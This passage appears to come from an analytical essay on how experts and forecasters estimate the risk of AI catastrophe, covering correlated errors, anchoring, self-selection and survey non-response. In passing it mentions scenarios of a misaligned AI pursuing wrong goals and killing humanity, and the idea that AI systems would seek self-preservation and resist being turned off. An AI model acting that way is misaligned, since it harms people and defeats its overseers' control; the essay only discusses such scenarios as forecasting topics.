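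In the survey of 2025 forecasts, a few questions of this type had respondents predict whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasters had to predict the company's classifications as well as its models' abilities, so these answers are harder to use than a count of failed pumps.

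Skill on such questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. General forecasting skill has carried over poorly to AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, but Alexander notes that both keep underestimating AI. The step from predicting next year's benchmarks to predicting whether humanity survives is much larger than the step from predicting elections to predicting benchmarks.

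A good record on capabilities would also settle a point on which the two sides mostly agree, since both already expect powerful AI this century. Forecasters can also expect faster progress without expecting disaster. Between 2025 and 2026, the LEAP superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, but 70 percent still predicted a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

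Two forecasters can agree on one step and still be far apart on the total. In the earlier example with four steps, the concerned forecaster's total was 256 times the sceptic's. If a record of accurate capability forecasts persuaded the sceptic to accept the other's figure for the first step, their totals would still differ by a factor of 64.

Smaller harms are more relevant than benchmarks, but they involve today's AI systems, while the disagreement is mainly about systems that nobody has built. In nuclear power, by contrast, a reactor that has a near miss is usually the same design as the one that might melt down. Researchers also have no accepted model, comparable to a fault tree, for converting a rate of small AI accidents into a probability of a catastrophic one. A serious accident could even lower the risk of catastrophe if governments responded well to it.

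Alexander reports that the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position. They can directly observe how often each outcome occurs, and change one thing to measure its effect. With enough replays, they could also check forecasts of very rare outcomes without a long record. It is uncertain whether the results would apply to real disasters, since a game has fixed rules that its designers fully know.

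The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent, so the result would favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one if he does not.

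## Whether shared assumptions make the spread too narrow

The XPT's superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If forecasters of catastrophe also err in the same direction, the disagreement between them understates how wrong they could all be. This is possible even though their estimates run from below one in a million to almost 100 percent, because the middle of a wide range can still be too high or too low.

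Suppose a hundred people give answers from 0.01 to 95 percent, with a median of 3 percent, and all of them have overlooked something that should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. Correcting the mistake moves the lowest answer to 0.1 percent and the highest to 99.5 percent, so the range still covers nearly all possible probabilities, but the median rises to 24 percent. If the overlooked factor should instead divide the odds by ten, the median would fall to 0.3 percent.

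### What a wide range can hide

Forecasters who disagree about the overall probability of catastrophe can still share a mistaken estimate of one of its inputs. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended about 170-fold apart on existential catastrophe, yet both put the probability that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 at about 90 percent. If the right figure were 10 percent, and a catastrophe required such AI, both groups' catastrophe estimates would be about nine times too high and still 170-fold apart. If 90 percent were too low, the error would hardly matter, because the right figure couldn't be above 100 percent.

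A survey can also draw on one community whose members think alike. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer for AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording differed slightly, but someone who had seen only one of these surveys would not have known how different the other group's answers were.

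Estimates don't cover outcomes that nobody asked about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some catastrophes don't fit neatly into any of their 24 categories. Their scale of harm also left out harm to animals and AI systems. Any such omission makes the total too low, just as a reactor's estimated risk is too low if the list of paths to a core melt is incomplete.

### How many independent experts a hundred experts are worth

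Statisticians have a formula for how much a shared error reduces the information a large group of experts provides. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that experts with correlated errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent experts.

Suppose n experts estimate some quantity, such as the height at which an embankment will fail. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Each error is then the sum of a part that everybody shares, with variance rσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging the estimates cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part:

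variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The average of m independent experts has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, m is 100/50.5, so the group is equivalent to about two independent experts. The table gives values of m.

| Number of experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
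| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A group of experts with correlation r is never worth more than 1/r independent experts, however large the group is. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call this result surprising because it means that adding one more correlated expert usually helps very little. At a correlation of 0.5, the 101st expert adds about 0.0002 of an independent expert.

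Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a survey of professional forecasters of the American economy that began in 1968. Averaging many forecasts still left about 80 percent of a single forecaster's squared error for economic growth and about 60 percent for inflation. These percentages are the correlations in the formula, so even an unlimited number of these economists would be only as accurate as 1.25 independent forecasters on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Most of the improvement came from the first five to ten forecasters.

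The spread between experts reflects only the part of each expert's error that the others don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part is just as large, so the group's average will typically miss the true value by about as much as a single expert differs from that average. An analyst who assumes that 100 experts are independent will calculate an error bar based on a tenth of that distance, which makes it ten times too narrow. Adding more experts narrows it further.

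Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are from their answers to a single question, because a shared error moves all the answers by the same amount. Diebold and colleagues could measure the correlation because they had decades of outcomes to compare with the forecasts. There are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe, so a wide spread of estimates is compatible with a small shared error or an enormous one.

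### From quantities to probabilities

A similar result holds when experts estimate a probability, such as that of AI catastrophe, rather than a quantity like a height. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that a group of dependent experts who give probabilities is worth at most the same number of independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same formula for the probability of an event, assuming that the logarithms of the experts' odds follow bell curves. In Kahn's model, everyone starts from the same probability, and each expert's evidence moves the logarithm of the odds up or down. If the experts are well calibrated and equally good, the evidence of n experts is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) times the evidence of one.

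When experts estimate a height, the correlation between them changes only how far their average is likely to miss, but when they estimate a probability, it also changes what the combined estimate should be. The two experts in the discussion of Dempster's rule both started at 1 percent, and their evidence raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent. If they found separate evidence, the combined estimate is 81 percent. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 37 percent, and if they both relied on the same evidence it is 17 percent.

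Independent experts can therefore justify a combined estimate outside the range of their own answers. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* makes the more general point that if forecasters make accurate use of different information, no average or median of their answers makes full use of it. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) describe two earlier experiments consistent with this. When people probably relied on different knowledge, averaging the estimates of up to 21 of them made it steadily easier to tell true statements from false ones, but averaging up to 60 estimates barely helped when people probably had the same information.

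Treating correlated estimates as independent can also make the combined estimate worse. Kahn simulated ten experts and found that adding up their evidence as if it were independent worked well at a correlation of zero, but quickly got worse as the correlation or the number of experts grew. A simple average was underconfident at low correlations, but did about as well as Kahn's full model at a correlation of 0.5. People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so averaging their answers is safer than adding up their evidence, though it doesn't remove the error they share.

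### Assumptions that forecasters may share

Since nobody can measure the correlation, the best alternative is to find premises that many forecasters share and ask how their estimates would change if each premise were false.

Forecasters may share the assumption that a catastrophe requires a single AI system that pursues the wrong goals. Many of the XPT participants' stories involved such a system. In one, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. Saeri and colleagues describe a route with no such system. Ordinary people have some power because economies and governments need their work and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes, boycotts and votes lose their force, even if every system does what its owner wants. If forecasters have left this route out, their estimates are too low. How much too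 low depends on the definition of catastrophe, because a total loss of influence would count towards a permanent loss of human control but not towards the XPT's figure for extinction.

Forecasters may also share the assumption that progress will be gradual. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasts based on trends assume continuity, so they can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A breakthrough would leave less time to prepare, which should raise estimates, while a plateau should lower them. Many worried forecasters assume nearly the opposite of gradual progress, that AI will soon speed up AI research itself. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Davidson in which AI might go from helping researchers slightly to replacing them within a few years. The result depends mainly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is very uncertain. If forecasters who rely on this speedup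 are wrong about it, their estimates are too high.

Forecasters may also assume that warning signs would come before a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks an alarming accident by 2035 is 90 percent likely if a catastrophe is coming and 10 percent likely if not. If no such accident happened by then, she would lower her estimate to about 1.2 percent. But if dangerous systems give no more warning than safe ones, the lack of an accident is not evidence of safety, and she should have stayed at 10 percent. Even Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. If the assumption is false, estimates that rely on it are too low, and the error grows with each uneventful year. People who assume there will be no warning could instead be putting the risk too high, because a visible accident would give governments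 a chance to act.

The last possible shared assumption is that institutions will respond as they have before, which Saeri and colleagues built into their business-as-usual scenario. Their experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but the two could fail together, like the control rods. Competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Estimates should rise if institutions do worse than before and fall if they do better. Three of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had lowered theirs for the second reason.

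Forecasters can share habits of thought as well as beliefs. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If forecasters treat 5 percent as a modest answer whenever they are ignorant, they will overestimate rare dangers. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. Ed's habit could partly explain this, but so could real concern or the study's fairly low bar for catastrophe. titotal also describes normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to be like the present, which would make estimates too low.

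Sceptics and worried people tend to hold different assumptions, so their errors are probably correlated mostly within each camp. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that if the camps are independent of each other, an analyst should average the estimates within each camp and then take a weighted average of those averages. Suppose 90 people in one camp average 30 percent and ten in another average 2 percent. Weighting all 100 people equally gives 27 percent. But if errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.5, the 90 people provide as much information as 2.0 independent experts and the ten provide as much as 1.8. The two camps should therefore get nearly equal weight, which gives about 17 percent. This method doesn't correct errors that come from premises both camps accept.

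### Published estimates as anchors

Survey organisers can themselves create a correlation between answers. The organisers of the XPT gave participants background material that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts saw one another's answers and their own earlier ones, already filled in. This is useful because someone who has misread a definition can notice and correct the mistake, and people can learn from one another's arguments. But the spread also narrows when people move towards a number they have just seen, even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

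Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the XPT's published medians will influence later tournaments. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. In a repeat, the easiest way to do that would be to give a number near the published median, which everyone can look up. Participants would then agree more closely, which an observer could mistake for growing confidence in the original figure.

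titotal describes how an anchor could spread with no survey at all. A prominent thinker is asked about a new danger and guesses 5 percent. Other specialists have the number in mind when they make their own estimates, and less confident people defer to the specialists, until 5 percent becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate position instead.

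In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2024) calculates how much an average forecast can be distorted when experts take account of each other's estimates. In one example, three experts privately estimate 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. The expert who estimates 5 is in contact with the other two, who are not in contact with each other. If each expert reports the average of their own estimate and those they can see, they report 3, 3 and 4, and the average rises to 3.3. Fernandes finds that, among sparsely connected groups, this distortion is greatest when everyone listens to one central person, and that it is smallest when everyone has the same number of contacts.

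The effect is much stronger in a large group. Suppose 100 people start with independent estimates. Ninety-nine of them then average their own estimate with the original estimate of one famous forecaster, who reports the average of all 100 original estimates. The famous forecaster's original estimate now makes up almost half of the group's average, which is only about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates. The reported estimates are about half as far apart as the originals, but the typical error of their average is five times as large.

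### Missed AI progress as evidence

The best evidence that AI forecasters share errors is that most of them underestimated AI progress. If their errors had been independent, some groups would have been well above the truth and others well below it. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have also shifted toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

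Sarma and colleagues think this trend is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But these methods probably aren't independent. Forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys and the models, and everyone saw the same new AI systems. Several of the models also start from the number of computations a human brain performs, so an error in that figure would affect all of those models. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker support for the new dates than it looks. The agreement does suggest that the old dates shared an error, although forecasters might also have overreacted together to a few impressive products.

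Forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will progress have not necessarily misjudged how dangerous it is. Faster progress makes advanced AI more likely to arrive by a given date, but it may not change the probability of a catastrophe once such AI exists. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction rose only about fourfold when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. So even if they had been completely wrong about the date, correcting it would leave their median at half of what the experts gave without assuming any arrival date.

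The two errors could still have a common cause. Forecasters who underestimated AI because they expect the world to change slowly may underestimate its dangers for the same reason. But expecting slow change also made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts about climate technology, so it is not simply a mistake. The missed forecasts are good evidence that errors about AI can be strongly correlated, which is a reason to distrust narrow error bars around pooled estimates. They are only weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is higher than forecasters think.

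### How to find a shared assumption

Organisers can test a suspected assumption by asking each forecaster how likely it is to be true, and how likely a catastrophe is if it is true and if it is false. These conditional estimates show how much the total risk depends on the assumption, which a single question about the total would not. Suppose a typical forecaster is 90 percent sure that there will be clear warning signs, and puts the risk at 2 percent with them and 20 percent without. The total is 3.8 percent. If everyone's confidence in warning signs should have been 50 percent, the total would be 11 percent.

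Saeri and colleagues varied one assumption, how institutions would respond, by asking for estimates with and without cost-effective precautions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investments, strategies and diplomatic agreements, mainly because this would make the forecasts more useful to governments. The answers would also show which assumptions the forecasts depend on, but only among those that somebody has thought to question.

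To measure anchoring, organisers could randomly divide participants into two groups and show the earlier estimates to only one. If that group's answers were closer together, part of their agreement would come from having seen those estimates. Researchers could also repeat Diebold and colleagues' calculation on the XPT questions that have resolved, to measure how strongly forecasters' errors were correlated on each subject. The result might not hold for catastrophe, but using it would be better than assuming a correlation of zero.

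Finding a premise that nobody in the field has questioned probably requires outsiders. Sarma and colleagues suggest recruiting econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems. Recruiting from more regions may also help, since 79 percent of Saeri and colleagues' experts came from Europe or North America. An outsider who rejects a common premise may know less about AI, so the disagreement wouldn't show who is right, but it would give the organisers a new conditional question to put to everybody. They would need to collect the outsiders' answers before showing them any published estimates, or those estimates could anchor the outsiders too.

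## Whether self-selection pushes AI risk estimates up or down

People who reject a premise have little reason to join a field built on it, so nearly everyone in the field may accept it even if outsiders don't. Few people would spend a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe if they thought one was practically impossible.

In engineering, the people who estimated a risk often built or operated the machine and had an interest in a low estimate, as NASA's managers did before Challenger. A regulator who suspects this has good reason to raise their estimates. Many estimates of AI catastrophe come from people who took up the subject because AI already worried them, so raising those estimates could make them less accurate.

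### A model of self-selection

Suppose 1,000 people have an opinion about the probability of AI catastrophe. Of these, 900 think it is 1 percent and 100 think it is 30 percent, so the mean is 3.9 percent. Then 1 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second become estimators, meaning that they publish an estimate or answer a survey. That makes nine people at 1 percent and 20 people at 30 percent, with a mean of

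(9 × 1 + 20 × 30) / 29 = 21 percent

The estimators' mean is more than five times the mean of the whole population, and their median is 30 percent instead of 1 percent, even though nobody changed their mind. Recruiting more estimators in the same way wouldn't narrow the gap, because 290 of them would have the same mean as 29.

Somebody who knew that worried people were 20 times as likely to become estimators could undo the effect by giving each of them a twentieth of the weight. But nobody knows this ratio for AI, and the answer depends heavily on it:

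| How many times as likely worried people are to become estimators | Mean of the whole population, given the same 29 estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 5 | 9.9% |
| 20 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.6% |

Even with the right ratio, the result is only the average opinion of 1,000 people, who may all be wrong.

### Who enters the field

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection starts with career choice, because many people become AI researchers in the belief that AI can change the world. Their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks AI is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do enormous harm. They say that in the smaller AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment. Reinforcement and signalling affect people after they join, so they aren't selection, but they would also push estimates up.

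*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) fits this account. In it, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lowest answer, 5 percent, equalled the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey's organisers acknowledge that the group selected itself. One reader objected that they had also invited people partly for their views, and a commenter replying for the organisers thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader pointed out that people who think advanced AI is far off are also less likely to become AI safety leaders, so selection probably affects the group's forecasts of when it will arrive too.

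People outside such groups also worry about AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. They were still less worried than the summit group, especially since ten million deaths is a much lower threshold than extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters. They say the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize existential risk, and that people worried about that risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The AI Digest survey about 2025 is consistent with this, since most of its respondents saw a substantial risk of disaster from AI.

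The idea that self-selection pushes estimates up fits superforecasters less well, since their median for extinction in the XPT was well below the AI experts'. It might have been lower still without selection, but superforecasters clearly don't always give high numbers. They also don't always give lower numbers than experts. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median expert 62 percent.

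### Non-response in the AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of AI researchers in general avoid the selection that comes with choosing a career in AI safety, but researchers can still choose whether to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of those with working addresses. The median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. On a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 38 percent gave at least 10 percent.

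Because 85 percent of researchers did not answer, these answers alone are weak evidence about the whole field. The share of the field that would answer 10 percent or more could be anywhere from 6 percent, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below that, to 91 percent, if none of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible. In a comment on the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers are three times as likely to answer. In that case, the share of the field that puts the risk at 10 percent or more would be about 17 percent, instead of the 38 percent found among respondents. A much smaller bias could change the headline result. The field's true median would be below 5 percent if researchers who put the risk at 5 percent or more were just over 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others.

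Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes several checks on self-selection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation called the topic "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organisers offered everyone 50 dollars or an equivalent reward, to give people without strong views a reason to answer too. Only about 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so researchers did not leave in large numbers when they came to the questions about extinction.

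Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have answered the survey because AI risk mattered to them. Only 10 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. These findings make it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result. They are weaker evidence about researchers who skip the survey because they consider the subject silly, since people who have dismissed AI risk may answer quite differently from people who have barely thought about it.

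Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that some people decline because of their opinions. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of people are too few to measure how often people decline for such reasons.

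The organisers also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to answer as the average, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. These differences distort the results in different directions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, while people who had studied in Asia gave a higher median risk, so a survey with more of them would have shown a higher risk.

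*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey by a different team, also found that respondents were cited less and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents. Respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first AI Impacts survey, found only small demographic differences but could not rule out bias from unmeasured variables. A researcher's opinion about AI risk is one such variable, because nobody can look it up for people who don't respond.

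### Sceptics who give no number

Thomas Dietterich, a sceptic and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect an AI apocalypse (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A vague invitation can't prevent this kind of non-response, because he decided after he had seen the questions.

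Self-selection was a concern before the AI Impacts surveys too. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, quote a conference speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and thought it ignored the failure of all work in AI. They then emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to press them for a reply. Three answered, and their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. But the other 25 did not reply, and they probably included the people most opposed to the survey.

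LeCun has also declined to give a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider such numbers too poorly justified to guide policy, give none in their essay. Leaving out sceptics can change a pooled estimate a lot. In the earlier example with five forecasters, the logarithmic pool rose from 3.7 to 14.3 percent when the most sceptical one dropped out. But an organiser can't assign a low number to everyone who declines, because someone who thinks no number is justified may not think the risk is small. The organiser can at least publish how many people declined and what reasons they gave.

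### Field's survey and two explanations for it

People who know more about AI safety tend to worry more about AI, so scepticism could come from ignorance. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of them were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

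The participants rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

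Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If reading the arguments makes people worried, well-read people will worry more. But the survey would show the same pattern if worried people were more likely to read about AI safety. The correlation also doesn't show whether the belief is true, since people who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of toxicology are probably more careful around lead paint.

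Much of the correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the safety terms better than the other respondents and disagreed far more strongly with the claim that the risks are overstated. Field also warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If sceptics who know the research well ignore such surveys because they are tired of them, the results will make sceptics look less informed than they are.

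Field also tested directly whether learning changes concern, by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

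The adversarial collaboration is better evidence that scepticism doesn't come mainly from ignorance, since eight weeks of study and argument hardly changed the sceptics' median estimate. But these sceptics had already heard many of the arguments during the XPT, so they may have been harder to persuade than researchers who had never heard them.

### Pressures towards lower estimates

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and don't discuss them, given their view of who bears the burden of proof. But anyone who wants the most accurate estimate has to consider pressures in both directions. There is less data on the downward pressures, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

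Companies that sell AI have a commercial interest in low estimates, much as NASA did. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But only about 18 participants worked in industry, so the gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. Some companies may also benefit from talk of danger, because it makes their products sound powerful. Organisations that work on AI risk have an interest in high estimates, because they need donors to believe the risk is serious. Foundations that support work on existential risk funded the AI Impacts surveys. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there was little reason to please the funders, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents, which was meant to reduce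 bias.

Worried employees may also leave AI companies. Suppose the 1,000 people in the model all work for one company, and half of the worried ones leave along with 5 percent of the others. The mean among those who stay falls from 3.9 to 2.6 percent. If the people who left join AI safety organisations, the average there will probably rise, and the two groups will disagree more even though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of both groups would still get the original mean. The departures matter more when a government relies on a company's own staff to assess its systems.

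Career pressures work differently, because they change what people say but may not change what they believe. A researcher who privately thinks the risk is 20 percent may say 5 percent in public, or say nothing, if colleagues would consider the higher number alarmist. In a group that treats high estimates as a sign of commitment, a researcher might exaggerate instead. Anonymous surveys reduce both problems, and comparing people's anonymous answers with their public ones would show how much they understate or exaggerate.

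### Ranking risks by estimated size

The way people choose which risks to study can also produce high estimates. Suppose an analyst estimates the probabilities of ten threats to humanity, each with a true probability of one in 1,000. Her errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so she is as likely to overestimate a threat as to underestimate it. She then concentrates on the threat she rated most probable. The largest overestimate among ten threats is on average about 1.5 orders of magnitude, so that threat will typically seem to have a probability of about 3.5 percent, 35 times too high. With 100 threats, the top estimate would typically be about 32 percent.

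Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is weaker when the threats really do differ. If their true probabilities also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation t, and the errors have standard deviation s, the analyst should multiply each estimate's distance from the average, in orders of magnitude, by

t² / (t² + s²)

A threat that looks 100 times as likely as the average one is probably only about ten times as likely when t and s are equal, and about 63 times as likely when t is three times s. The curse also makes poorly understood threats more likely to top the list, because their estimates have larger errors in both directions and only overestimated threats reach the top. The curse is therefore a reason to lower estimates for AI, whereas overconfidence about small probabilities is a reason for engineers to raise theirs.

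It is unclear how much this matters for AI. A forecaster who estimates only the risk from AI hasn't ranked anything, but organisers may have asked her about AI because somebody else ranked it highly. If she works from her own evidence, her errors are as likely to be low as high, and her estimate corrects the earlier one. If she relies on the same mistaken premise or starts from the published number, the overestimate remains. Errors that affect all of an analyst's estimates equally don't cause this problem, because they don't change the ranking. People who give high estimates for AI also tend to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of their errors are probably of this kind.

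The survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covered 24 risks, gives some idea of the size of the effect. The interval around their figure of 21.5 percent implies a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If all 24 risks were equally likely and had standard errors of that size, the highest average would typically be about five points too high. This accounts only for chance in which experts joined the panel. If most experts share an exaggerated fear of one risk, the overestimate could be much larger.

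### Selected estimates can still be right

An engineer may join a dam's safety team because she noticed a crack in the wall. The crack is real even though she was worried before she took the job. Similarly, some people joined the field of AI safety because they had studied the arguments and found them convincing. Whether those arguments are good doesn't depend on what their colleagues believe.

In the model, selection raised the mean from 3.9 to 21 percent. That moved the mean closer to the truth if the true risk is 30 percent, but further away if it is 1 percent. Either way, selection makes headcounts less informative. If people formed their opinions before joining the field, 20 of 29 specialists would say 30 percent whether the risk was high or low, so their majority is not strong evidence for that estimate. The same caution applies to a company where nearly all the staff consider the risk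 small.

The engineers' upward correction therefore doesn't apply to AI risk estimates as a general rule. Self-selection probably raises the average risk estimate among AI safety leaders, though nobody knows by how much. The AI Impacts surveys are unlikely to have a large upward bias, but a moderate one could have raised the median. At AI companies, commercial interest and the departure of worried staff may bias estimates downward.

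### How to separate selection from learning

A smaller survey with a higher response rate would give better evidence of what AI researchers think. If organisers picked 400 at random and paid enough for 90 percent to answer, and 38 percent of those gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share in the whole sample would be between 34 and 44 percent, whatever the non-respondents thought. Grace suggests paying some people much more than 50 dollars and measuring the effect. If the better-paid group responded more often and gave lower estimates, that would be good evidence that ordinary surveys miss sceptics. AI Impacts tried a version of this in 2023 by offering a reward to one random group and not to another. The paid group responded much more often, but AI Impacts then offered everyone the reward, so comparing the two groups' final answers would provide little evidence.

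To find out whether worried people are more likely to become AI researchers, a study would have to record people's estimates before they enter the field, for example by asking new computer science students or applicants to AI safety fellowships, and then follow them for several years. Even a perfect sample of current AI researchers can't show this. If the people who later work on AI safety already gave high estimates at the start, selection explains why their estimates differ from other people's, but if they began with the same estimates as everyone else, something changed their minds afterwards.

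An experiment could show what changes people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend, so any change in their views might not occur in people who stayed at home. An oversubscribed course on AI safety could allocate its places by lottery and ask all the applicants for their estimates a year later. Any difference between those who got a place and those who didn't, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the course, though the result would apply only to the kind of people who apply. Organisers could also send the reading list to a third group, chosen at random, to study alone. If that group's estimates rose as much as those of the people on the course, the arguments would be the more likely cause. If they rose much less, the teachers and classmates probably had more influence.

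## How the three readings change a decision against a limit

Studies that follow people into the field would take years, but governments and AI companies have to make decisions now. To judge whether the risk from AI is tolerable, they need a tolerance limit, estimates in the same units, and a rule for which figure to compare with the limit. The verdict can depend as much on these choices as on the estimates.

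### Limits proposed for AI

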